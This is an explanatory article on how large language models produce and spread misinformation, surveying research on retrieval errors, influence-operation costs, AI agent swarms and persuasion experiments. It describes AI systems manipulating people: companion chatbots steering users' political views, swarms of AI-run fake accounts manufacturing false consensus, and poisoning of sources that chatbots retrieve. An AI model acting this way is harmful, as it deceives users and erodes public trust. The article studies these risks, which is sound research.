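# Misinformation from large language models and how it depends on the information environment

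## How language models produce falsehoods and how falsehoods reach people

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Since these tools reached the general public in late 2022, researchers and journalists have warned that they would make misinformation worse, while other researchers have called the fear overblown. They disagree about how much generated text changes what people believe, and about whether it does more or less damage where false content already circulates widely.

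Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, instead treat the two as separate categories, using "misinformation" for falsehoods that people may spread with harmless or unknown intentions. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts anything that contradicts the best available evidence as misinformation, whether it is an honest mistake or a lie. The broader sense suits language models better because a chatbot's error often has no author whose motives anyone could examine.

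An information environment is the set of sources, channels, audiences and institutions that correct errors through which people who share a place or language learn about the world. The same false claim may fare quite differently in a town with two newspapers, a public broadcaster and a fact-checking desk than in a town where news arrives mostly as forwarded messages, in a language few journalists write in.

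### Three routes to a false statement

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks whether the finished sentence is true. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives "Canberra" a very high probability and "Sydney" a low one. These probabilities come from patterns in the text the model learned from, and from later rounds of training in which developers reward good answers.

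Language models produce false statements in three ways. The simplest is when a person asks for one. Given a short instruction, a model can write a fake news report or a hundred indignant comments within seconds. Developers train their models to refuse some of these requests, but refusal has limits because a false news report and a page of a novel can contain the same sentences. Someone who sincerely believes that a herb cures diabetes may also ask for a leaflet about it. The leaflet would be misinformation but not disinformation, because the person doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

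A model can also repeat a falsehood that somebody else wrote, either in its training text or on a page that the system has just looked up. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) argues that falsehoods in training text are a particular problem in medicine, because posts that question medical science tend to do far better on social media than posts that defend it, so text collected from the web often contains too many of them. Falsehoods on looked-up pages can cause errors too. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Nobody meant that joke to trick Google, but some people do try to trick these systems, by filling data voids (topics on which few reliable sources exist) or by LLM grooming, which means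 publishing falsehoods in bulk for models to pick up.

Finally, a model can invent information, which researchers call hallucination or confabulation. Asked for the birth date of an obscure painter, for example, it may supply a plausible date whether or not its training text contained the right one. In one of Shao's examples, an Air Canada chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a legal case involving the airline. Shao argues that invention will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token, but how often it happens varies a great deal by topic. Shao cites a finding that ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific subjects with a broad consensus, well below the rates in earlier studies, though Shao calls the evidence episodic.

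These errors can look identical from the outside, and CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article from a Washington research institute, points out that no one can immediately assign a given error to a single cause. The cause still matters because the remedies differ. Training a model to refuse requests does not stop it from inventing things, and cleaner training text does little about a user who deliberately asks for a falsehood. The causes also depend on the information environment to different degrees. Repetition depends on it directly, because a model can repeat only what somebody has published. Invention depends on it less obviously, but models are more reliable on subjects with plenty of good text than on those where it is scarce. If someone publishes a model's invention on the web, a later model may learn and repeat it.

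### How a search-connected chatbot builds an answer

A model's training text stops at some date, so many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ferentinos and colleagues describe two steps, in which the system fetches relevant material and the model then writes its answer with that material as context. Errors can enter at more points than these two steps show. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the mayor of a small town resigned last night.

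1. The model turns the question into a search query. The question takes the resignation for granted, so the query probably will too.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The ranking reflects how well each page matches the query and various signs of its standing, none of which is the same as truth. If no reporter has covered the story yet, a rumour on a local blog may come top.
3. The software opens some of these pages and extracts the passages that fit the question best.
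4. It places those passages in the model's input, next to the question and the developer's standing instructions. The user normally sees none of this.
5. The model produces an answer token by token, exactly as before, except that the passages now make some continuations much likelier than others. If three of them say that the mayor resigned over a bribe, the answer will very likely say so as well.
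6. The system attaches links to the pages. A link shows where a statement is supposed to have come from. It does not guarantee that the page supports the statement, still less that the page is right.

Retrieval therefore reduces invented claims but exposes the model to errors in its sources. A model with relevant text in its input is less likely to make things up, and Ferentinos and colleagues call the technique powerful for reducing hallucinations, though not for eliminating them. But their description assumes that the material comes from a verified collection of sources, and they call the open web "a highly adversarial space". Shao also lists conflicting sources and deliberately poisoned pages among the technique's weaknesses. The quality of a search-connected chatbot's answers depends heavily on what it finds, and so on the state of the surrounding information environment.

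### From production to action

A falsehood has to go through several stages before it causes harm. Somebody or something has to produce it (production) and get it in front of people (distribution). Those people have to notice and read it (attention), accept it (belief), and then do something they would not otherwise have done, such as refusing a vaccine or staying home on election day (action). Correction can interrupt the process at any stage, so the falsehood also has to go uncorrected or have its effect before the correction arrives.

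A hypothetical example shows why these stages should be considered separately. Suppose a false post appears in the feeds of 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 read it, 500 believe it, and 10 act on it. If a language model can write ten such posts for the cost of one, the number of people who act rises from 10 to 100 only if each additional post finds as many new readers as the first did and those readers are just as easy to convince.

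Language models most clearly reduce the effort of producing misinformation. They also make it easier to rewrite one claim in many styles or for many audiences, though it is disputed whether this matters much when readers' attention is scarce. They make distribution only partly easier. A model can write the posts for a thousand fake accounts, but the people running the accounts still have to keep them from being deleted and attract followers.

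Someone who asks a chatbot a question is already waiting for the reply, so a false reply reaches them and gets their attention with almost no effort from anyone.

It is harder to judge whether people believe the falsehoods they see. Shao suggests that a fluent, authoritative tone may invite trust, but calls this speculative and says it needs testing. CSIS cites a study in which a chatbot gave people wrong information. After they used it, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 40% to 76%, and their willingness to answer "I don't know" dropped from 44% to 3%. These figures measure how readily people adopt a chatbot's errors, not how often chatbots make them.

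Language models could make misinformation easier or harder to correct. They can draft rebuttals as easily as falsehoods. In an experiment summarised by Farooq and de Vreese, Tang and colleagues showed American parents vaccine misinformation on Reddit, followed by a correction from either a bot or an ordinary user. Only the bot's correction worked in the first round, but the bot's corrections were no longer as effective when the parents saw misinformation a second time. When a model gives a false answer in a private chat, other people can't correct it because they can't see it.

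### How many people use chatbots

Falsehoods from language models could reach a very large audience. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). About half of U.S. adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

Far fewer people use them for news. In a Pew survey from August 2026, 15% of American adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Some 65% never do, and 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. In the same survey, 63% said they get news from television at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Internationally, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts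 weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7%. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, along with Southern and Eastern Europe. People in these places already rely more on online platforms for news.

Users are also far more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% versus 17%). This gap doesn't prove that using chatbots creates trust, because people who distrust them have good reason to avoid them.

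All these figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but still read generated text. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Many of them probably read only the summary. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found, in data from March 2025, that people who saw a summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. People who turn to chatbots specifically for news may be more careful. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Nearly half of those users therefore say they check the source regularly, though people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys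 of this kind.

### How to read the measures

Persuasion experiments report their results in several units, including points on a belief scale. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people an AI-written article claiming that a local bridge is unsafe, and give 1,000 others an article about gardening. Everyone then rates the statement "the bridge is unsafe" from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). If the gardening group averages 40 and the bridge group averages 46, the effect is 6 points.

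The researchers could instead count everyone who answered above 50 as a believer. Suppose 37% of the gardening group and 45% of the bridge group did so. The difference could be reported as 8 percentage points or as a 22% increase over the gardening group's 37%, which sounds much more alarming but describes the same people.

Expressing effects in standard deviations allows comparison between studies that used different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation here is 30 points, the effect is (46 − 40) / 30 = 0.2 standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also 0.2 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure practical importance, since a shift of a few percentage points can decide a close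 election.

An average effect of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest not at all. The estimate also has a margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is about 2.6 points either way, so the article almost certainly had some effect. With 100 in each group, it would be about 8.3 points, and the same result would be compatible with no effect.

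Participants in the invented experiment also all read the article and give their opinion straight afterwards, so the 6 points measure belief among people who have just read it. The experiment does not measure how many people would have stopped to read the article in an ordinary feed, or what readers would think of the bridge a month later.

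## The argument that cheaper text means more misinformation, and the reply

Researchers disagree mainly about which stages language models make easier, from producing misinformation to getting people to act on it. People who expect serious harm claim that models will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, tailor it to individual readers, and run large numbers of coordinated fake accounts.

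### More text and better text

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), published soon after ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford set out the quantity and quality arguments in detail. They studied influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to change what a public believes or does. They expected cheap text to attract new propagandists, let existing ones run larger campaigns, and help firms that sell propaganda to clients.

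In their cost argument, a propagandist pays a writer w dollars an hour to produce H posts, so each post costs w/H. With a language model, the writer could instead review R generated posts an hour, of which a share p are usable. Each usable post then takes an average of 1/p reviews and costs w/(p × R), plus a computing cost small enough to ignore. The model saves money whenever R/H is greater than 1/p. If one generated post in five is usable, the model saves money only if the writer can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

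Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of human-written posts from press reports about Russian operations, which suggested wages of roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post would cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an expected value of 44 cents. Generating a post with a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at 2023 prices. Musser found that a propagandist who still had a person check every post could save up to 70% of the cost of writing. For example, if a reviewer works four times as fast as a writer and keeps three posts in four, the expected cost of a usable post falls from 44 cents to about 15, nearly all of it wages.

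A propagandist who posts a model's text without checking it saves far more than one who checks. In 2023 Musser thought this would mainly suit campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters. Better models now make it practical for other campaigns too. Musser's figures cover only the writing, though, and some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for the posts than on the text.

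Individuals have already tried this. One researcher trained a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 new posts there. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted computer-generated comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers later could not tell them from comments by real people. Goldstein and colleagues reason that if a student can do this, political actors can too. These cases show that one person can easily produce and submit such text, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

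"Better quality" partly means fewer giveaways. Investigators often uncover influence operations through repeated wording, odd slang or plagiarism. Russian military intelligence ran a news site called the Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists, and it was exposed after an editor at another publication noticed that these journalists were copying one another. Another Russian operation later hired real freelance writers, who looked into their employer and exposed it. A model writes new text every time, can do so in languages the operators don't speak, and removes the need to hire outsiders who might investigate the operation.

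All this helps an operation survive, but it doesn't necessarily make its claims convincing. In an early experiment that Goldstein and colleagues cite, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real ones written by human propagandists.

### Tailored conversation and crowds of fake people

A chatbot can tailor its message to each user, whereas an advertiser cannot film a separate celebrity endorsement for each customer. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of someone who watches a political debate and then messages a virtual romantic partner, a chatbot designed to act as a companion. The chatbot asks what they thought of the debate and steers the conversation toward doubts about one candidate. It can continue without tiring, and the system behind it can draft many replies and pick the one most likely to persuade.

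Companion chatbots were already popular when the paper was written. Xiaoice, originally a Microsoft product in Asia, had reached 660 million users by 2020. According to its makers, a session averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

Burtell and Woodside's evidence that tailoring itself persuades is weaker. They cite a marketing survey in which 76% of customers were frustrated by recommendations that weren't personalised, but this is weak evidence that tailored messages can change someone's mind about, for example, a vaccine. They also say that machines may persuade less well than people because chatbots have no body language or first-hand experience, and because many people distrust new technology.

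The fourth claim is about numbers more than arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions). The agents keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate across platforms. Such a system might map a social network, place accounts in communities that seem receptive, test thousands of slightly different messages and spread the ones that do best.

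These researchers worry most about fake agreement. If ten neighbours independently say that the tap water smells odd, a reader has ten pieces of evidence. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the reader has one piece at most, but will count ten if they can't tell. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a swarm of such accounts could shift opinion without making a good argument.

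Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 as an example of what such systems might overcome. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame this partly on the limits of human labour. That may be right, since a few hundred employees can befriend only so many communities. But the exposure figures would also fit if only strong partisans cared to follow such accounts, and in that case a thousand more accounts would mostly compete for the same 1% of users.

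In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms of this kind are yet running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and models to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credible accounts, and models translating content and producing it in large volume and variety.

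### The reply: demand, attention and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, call these fears overblown. They reply to the quantity argument that extra supply raises consumption only if misinformation is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find, and they see no sign of either. Misinformation is plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members have no special access to false content, but they are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and so to seek it out. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. People also have limited attention.

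This reply is convincing for familiar stories. Anyone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous already has more material than they could ever read. It is less convincing for recent events. When the small-town mayor from the earlier example resigns overnight, there are no articles about it yet, true or false, so a fast writer has almost no competition. Demand for misinformation is also hard to separate from demand for information. As Goldstein and colleagues observe, people rarely ask to be misinformed, but they often want information that is easy to get and useful to them, and a false answer can meet that need.

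Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not reduce this cost. Their example is a hoax about an explosion near the Pentagon, which used a crude AI-generated image and briefly moved the stock market. An old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect. The hoax worked because it came from an account whose blue verification badge made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

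The same example shows that a change in a platform's rules can weaken the distribution bottleneck. Twitter had made its badges cheap and easy to get, which made distribution easier. Swarms of automated accounts would weaken the bottleneck further if they could win real followers without human help, although platforms could still delete the accounts.

People's limited attention may also protect them less from fake agreement than from extra articles, because reading ten more news stories takes an hour, while noticing that ten commenters agree takes a few seconds. The comments still have to appear under posts that people read to influence anyone.

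Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the quality argument by saying that propagandists could already make their work look more professional with tools like Photoshop, which has existed for decades. If they don't, it may be because a polished article seems less authentic or is harder to read. Most people also see so little misinformation that they would never notice an improvement. The Photoshop comparison works better for pictures than for text, however. A skilled designer could fake a photograph from any country, but before language models no tool let a Russian speaker write like a student in Accra. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that generative AI may improve propagandists' cultural fluency abroad.

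Field research on political campaigns gives a more general reason to doubt that mass persuasion is effective. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that contact from campaigns and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine further experiments on personal contact also averaged zero. Canvassers have friendly conversations with voters, so these results count against the idea that such conversations easily change votes.

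It is weaker evidence about factual beliefs. Simon and Altay also report that fact-checks reliably correct people's misperceptions but barely affect their political attitudes. People might likewise believe a falsehood without changing their vote, and that belief could still matter if it concerns a medicine or a polling date.

### Where conversation weakens the reply

Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that models could tailor messages well, partly because the models had no direct information about their users. In a footnote, they considered chatbots that form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but called the possibility "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further. Xiaoice already had hundreds of millions of users, so people were forming such relationships, and only their deliberate use to spread falsehoods was speculative. Someone who talks to a chatbot for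 an hour also gives it much of the personal information that the models supposedly lacked.

Other sceptics were more worried about conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute shortly after Meta's model LLaMA leaked in 2023, agreed that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. But they thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, for both disinformation and fraud.

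Their discussion of spam suggests why. Spammers may deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply. This makes sense when a human has to handle every reply. If a chatbot can talk to everyone who replies, a fraudster has less reason to deter skeptical people.

By 2025 the idea was no longer confined to footnotes, and Simon and Altay gave relationships between people and AI their own section. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon now accepts that the most advanced models can change people's opinions. Citing a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, he attributes this mainly to arguments packed with information and much less to tailoring. The 2023 doubts about tailoring have therefore held up fairly well, but the decision to leave conversational persuasion aside has not. Simon still expects little effect on elections,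 because the study paid people to talk to a model, whereas a real persuader has to reach people who are busy and suspicious of political messages.

The biggest gap in the 2023 reply is accidental misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention that models can invent plausible falsehoods, but they saw no clear way for well-intentioned users' mistakes to spread and create a significant risk for society. Their arguments about demand, attention and distribution all concern falsehoods that compete for readers. A chatbot's wrong answer already has its reader's attention, and it doesn't have to spread from person to person, because thousands of people can ask the same question and each get the same error.

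This matters more now that chatbots and AI summaries reach so many people. LLM grooming works through them too, so a propagandist can reach people without building an audience. Sceptics can still reply that most AI answers are right, but that is a claim about error rates, not demand.

### How large an advantage would misinformation need?

Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that reliable publishers can use generative AI too, and that people see far more reliable content than misinformation. For AI to tip the scales toward misinformation, they write, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content. They cite *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which doesn't state either number, though both follow from its model.

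The model gives an information environment a score. Let m be the share of misinformation in people's news, R the percentage of reliable items that people accept as true, and F the percentage of misinformation that they accept:

score = (1 − m) × R − m × F

The paper's main values are m = 5%, R = 60 and F = 30, which give a score of 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5. If AI raises acceptance of reliable news by r percentage points and acceptance of misinformation by f points, the score changes by (1 − m) × r − m × f. This change is zero when f/r = (1 − m)/m. That break-even factor is 95/5 = 19 when misinformation is 5% of the news, and 99/1 = 99 when it is 1%. Rounded, these are the 20 and the 100.

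The factor falls quickly as misinformation becomes more common. The last row below is a hypothetical case, such as a news diet of mostly forwarded messages and partisan pages.

| Share of misinformation (m) | Break-even factor (1 − m)/m | Score when R = 60 and F = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 59.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 55.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 33.0 |

If misinformation makes up 5% of the news people see, a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news would offset a rise in acceptance of misinformation from 30% to 49%. If it makes up 1%, no rise in acceptance of misinformation could offset that gain, because acceptance would have to rise by 99 points and can rise by only 70. If it makes up 30%, a rise from 30% to just over 32% would offset the gain.

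Acerbi and colleagues also report that eliminating all acceptance of misinformation would improve the score only as much as a one-point rise in the acceptance of reliable news. Their formula puts the equivalent at about 1.6 points, since eliminating acceptance adds 1.5 to the score and each point of reliable acceptance adds 0.95. The difference probably arises because the simulation draws each person's acceptance rate from a bell curve cut off at zero. When the average is set to zero, only the upper half of the curve remains, so people still accept about 8% of misinformation. Allowing for this lowers the equivalent to about 1.2 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect the break-even factor or the paper's main conclusion.

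The acceptance rates are rough. In an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, the same researchers explain that the 60% and 30% come from experiments with hand-picked headlines. A study that used popular stories less than three days old found 57% and 37%. The break-even factor depends only on m, so these rates don't affect it either.

That makes the choice of m important. Acerbi and colleagues collected estimates that misinformation makes up 0.7% to 6% of Americans' online news, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the UK. Most of these estimates come from studies that classify whole outlets as reliable or unreliable and leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes. Researchers disagree about how common false information is. Mercier debated this with the psychologist Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the swarm paper, on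 Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

A national average can also hide large differences between people. A share of 5% could mean that nine people in ten get 1% of their news from unreliable sources and the tenth gets 41%. The break-even factor for that tenth person is only 1.4.

The calculation also holds m fixed, although the quantity argument is that m will rise. If m doubled from 5% to 10% and acceptance rates stayed the same, the score would fall from 55.5 to 51. Acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by five percentage points to make up for that. Acerbi and colleagues did test a version in which misinformation becomes more common when people accept it. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was about a hundred times stronger for it than for reliable news, but that result depends on starting from a very small m. The factor of 20 to 100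 is therefore not a separate reply to the quantity argument, because it assumes that demand and attention will keep m low.

AI could also lower R, the acceptance of reliable news, if people learn that any text might be machine-made and so distrust all of it. When misinformation makes up 5% of news, a one-point fall in R does as much damage as a 19-point rise in the acceptance of misinformation. On the sceptics' own model, then, a loss of trust in good sources is a much bigger danger than more persuasive lies. Simon has since come close to this view, warning that careless use of AI by governments and news media could erode trust in them.

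Finally, the model gives every item equal weight, so a false report about a film star's divorce counts as much as a false report that an election has moved to Wednesday. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that each harmful falsehood could have a true counterpart that does equal good. In the election example, that works only if the correction reaches the people who believed the false report in time for them to vote.

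### Three predictions about place

Simon, Altay and Mercier say that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media. They can't rule out that generative AI will do more harm elsewhere, but say it might also do more good there. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* found similar psychological patterns across regions, even though misinformation often does the most harm outside North America and Western Europe. Any differences in the effect of language models would therefore more likely come from channels, trust and existing supply than from psychology. The arguments so far lead to three incompatible expectations about where the effect will be largest.

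**Existing networks increase the effect.** Some places have a misinformation ecosystem, a set of producers, channels and willing audiences through which false content already circulates. If distribution is the expensive part, these producers have already paid for it and can use cheap text at once. The break-even factor is also lower where misinformation is common.

Schroeder and colleagues' study of Africa also describes places where correction is weak. In Mali and Ethiopia, pressure on fact-checkers can lead them to avoid sensitive political claims, and about 68% of the Malian journalists and media workers in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, which limits how many people online misinformation can reach directly. But those who are online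 include journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows and local conversation. A claim spread this way may lose any sign that a machine wrote it, and an online correction may not reach the people who heard it.

This prediction gains support if, after producers adopt language models, exposure to false claims and belief in them rise most in places where trust is low and false claims already circulated widely. The increase should come mainly through channels that already had an audience.

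Where falsehoods are already abundant, people who want them have plenty, so generated text mostly replaces text that humans would have written. This applies Simon, Altay and Mercier's demand argument to the places they know least about. If it is right, machines will write a growing share of false content, but people will spend about as much time on it as they do now, and about as many will believe it.

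The clearest test would be to measure a producer's views before and after it switches to a language model and publishes ten times as many articles. If demand was already satisfied, each article should get about a tenth as many views as before. If total views grow substantially and the extra readers were not already getting similar stories elsewhere, that would be evidence against the prediction.

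**The effect is largest where costs had kept misinformation out.** Foreign propagandists have had little reason to learn a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, and local writers may be expensive. In Musser's figures, a post can cost 6 cents or $1.91 to write, depending on wages. If a model cuts the cost by two thirds, it saves 4 cents on the cheaper post and $1.27 on the more expensive one. A place with little homegrown misinformation could therefore see the sharpest change.

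Models write better in some languages than in others, however. Discussing African languages, Schroeder and colleagues write that a shortage of text makes models worse at writing propaganda, but also makes automated moderation and fact-checking worse. Propagandists can get around some of the difficulty by hiring local people or writing in a more widely spoken regional language. The effect of models on misinformation might therefore be largest in languages that models write well but few propagandists speak, and smaller in languages with the least text.

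A rise in false content from a low base soon after models became fluent in a language would support this prediction, if outsiders produced much of the content and local people read it. If the posts appeared but nobody read them, distribution would be the real barrier.

Counting generated articles can't show which of these predictions is right, because all of them allow for a large increase in output. Researchers need to know what people saw and believed before and after the increase, and whether to express the change in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose misinformation rises from 30% to 33% of the news in one country and from 1% to 2% in another. The first country has the larger increase in percentage points, which fits amplification, but the share in the second has doubled, which fits the removal of a cost barrier.

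## Experiments on how much AI-written text changes opinions

All three predictions assume that generated text can change readers' minds. Experiments can test that step separately from the others, because the researchers recruit the readers.

Most of these experiments work like the invented bridge experiment described earlier, except that people also rate the statement beforehand. Researchers recruit participants online, usually through a company that pays them to answer surveys. Software randomly assigns each person to receive a persuasive message or conversation, or to join a control group, which might chat about a harmless subject instead. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' final answers that exceeds the margin of error should come from the persuasion.

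The control group matters because people's answers change even when nothing has persuaded them. Someone who usually rates their support for a policy at about 80 out of 100 might happen to answer 90. Their next answer will probably be lower, whatever a chatbot tells them in between. A study that compared only the answers before and after the chat would count that drop as persuasion.

### Single messages from older models

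Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, ran an early test in December 2021. They collected six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, then used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now many generations old, to write three new articles on each topic. For each topic, they gave the model a sentence or two stating the original's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style.

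The team asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Several of the claims were false or debatable, so this experiment is more directly about misinformation than most that followed. The share who agreed was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% among readers of the real propaganda, and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's articles.

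A little human help closed the gap. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't contain the intended claim, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%, which was not statistically different from the original. With better-written instructions and only the most persuasive article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the most persuasive articles, and a propagandist would have to guess which ones those were.

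One short article probably produced a jump of 19 points because most respondents had never wondered who might fund the wall and had nothing else to go on. Effects were smaller on familiar policies. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages about policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax on 4,829 people. The AI-written messages moved opinion slightly, about as much as messages by ordinary people did. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults and found that persuasiveness increased less and less as models got larger.

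*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages tailored to each participant were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones, although researchers had expected tailoring to help. GPT-4 wrote the tailored messages in real time, using details about each participant. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics who warned against reading too much into this result. They had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expected later work to find some advantage to tailoring.

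Other studies from the same period had mixed results on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reported that such an advantage can remain even after a warning. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

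Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring depends on different groups responding differently to the same message, which is why it might help less than expected. If an argument about cost works about equally well on nurses, farmers and students, knowing who is a farmer doesn't help.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared how persuasive models and humans were, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But the estimates varied far more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular situation well. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average covers only models available by then, from GPT-3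 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates come from one-off messages.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The model had instructions to persuade the person of a set position. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after.

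People who had a persuasive conversation moved an average of 9.4 points further than the control group. Conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This advantage for conversation contradicts Argyle and colleagues' result, though the British study was much larger and used newer models. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

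The researchers then varied one thing at a time to see what made the difference.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
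| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table used a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of the far larger GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable added effect. These results suggest that a propagandist could do without the best commercial systems but would need a lot of data about what has persuaded people before.

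The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. They differ in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text. OpenAI's adjustments between August 2024 and March 2025 therefore increased the model's persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was aiming for this.

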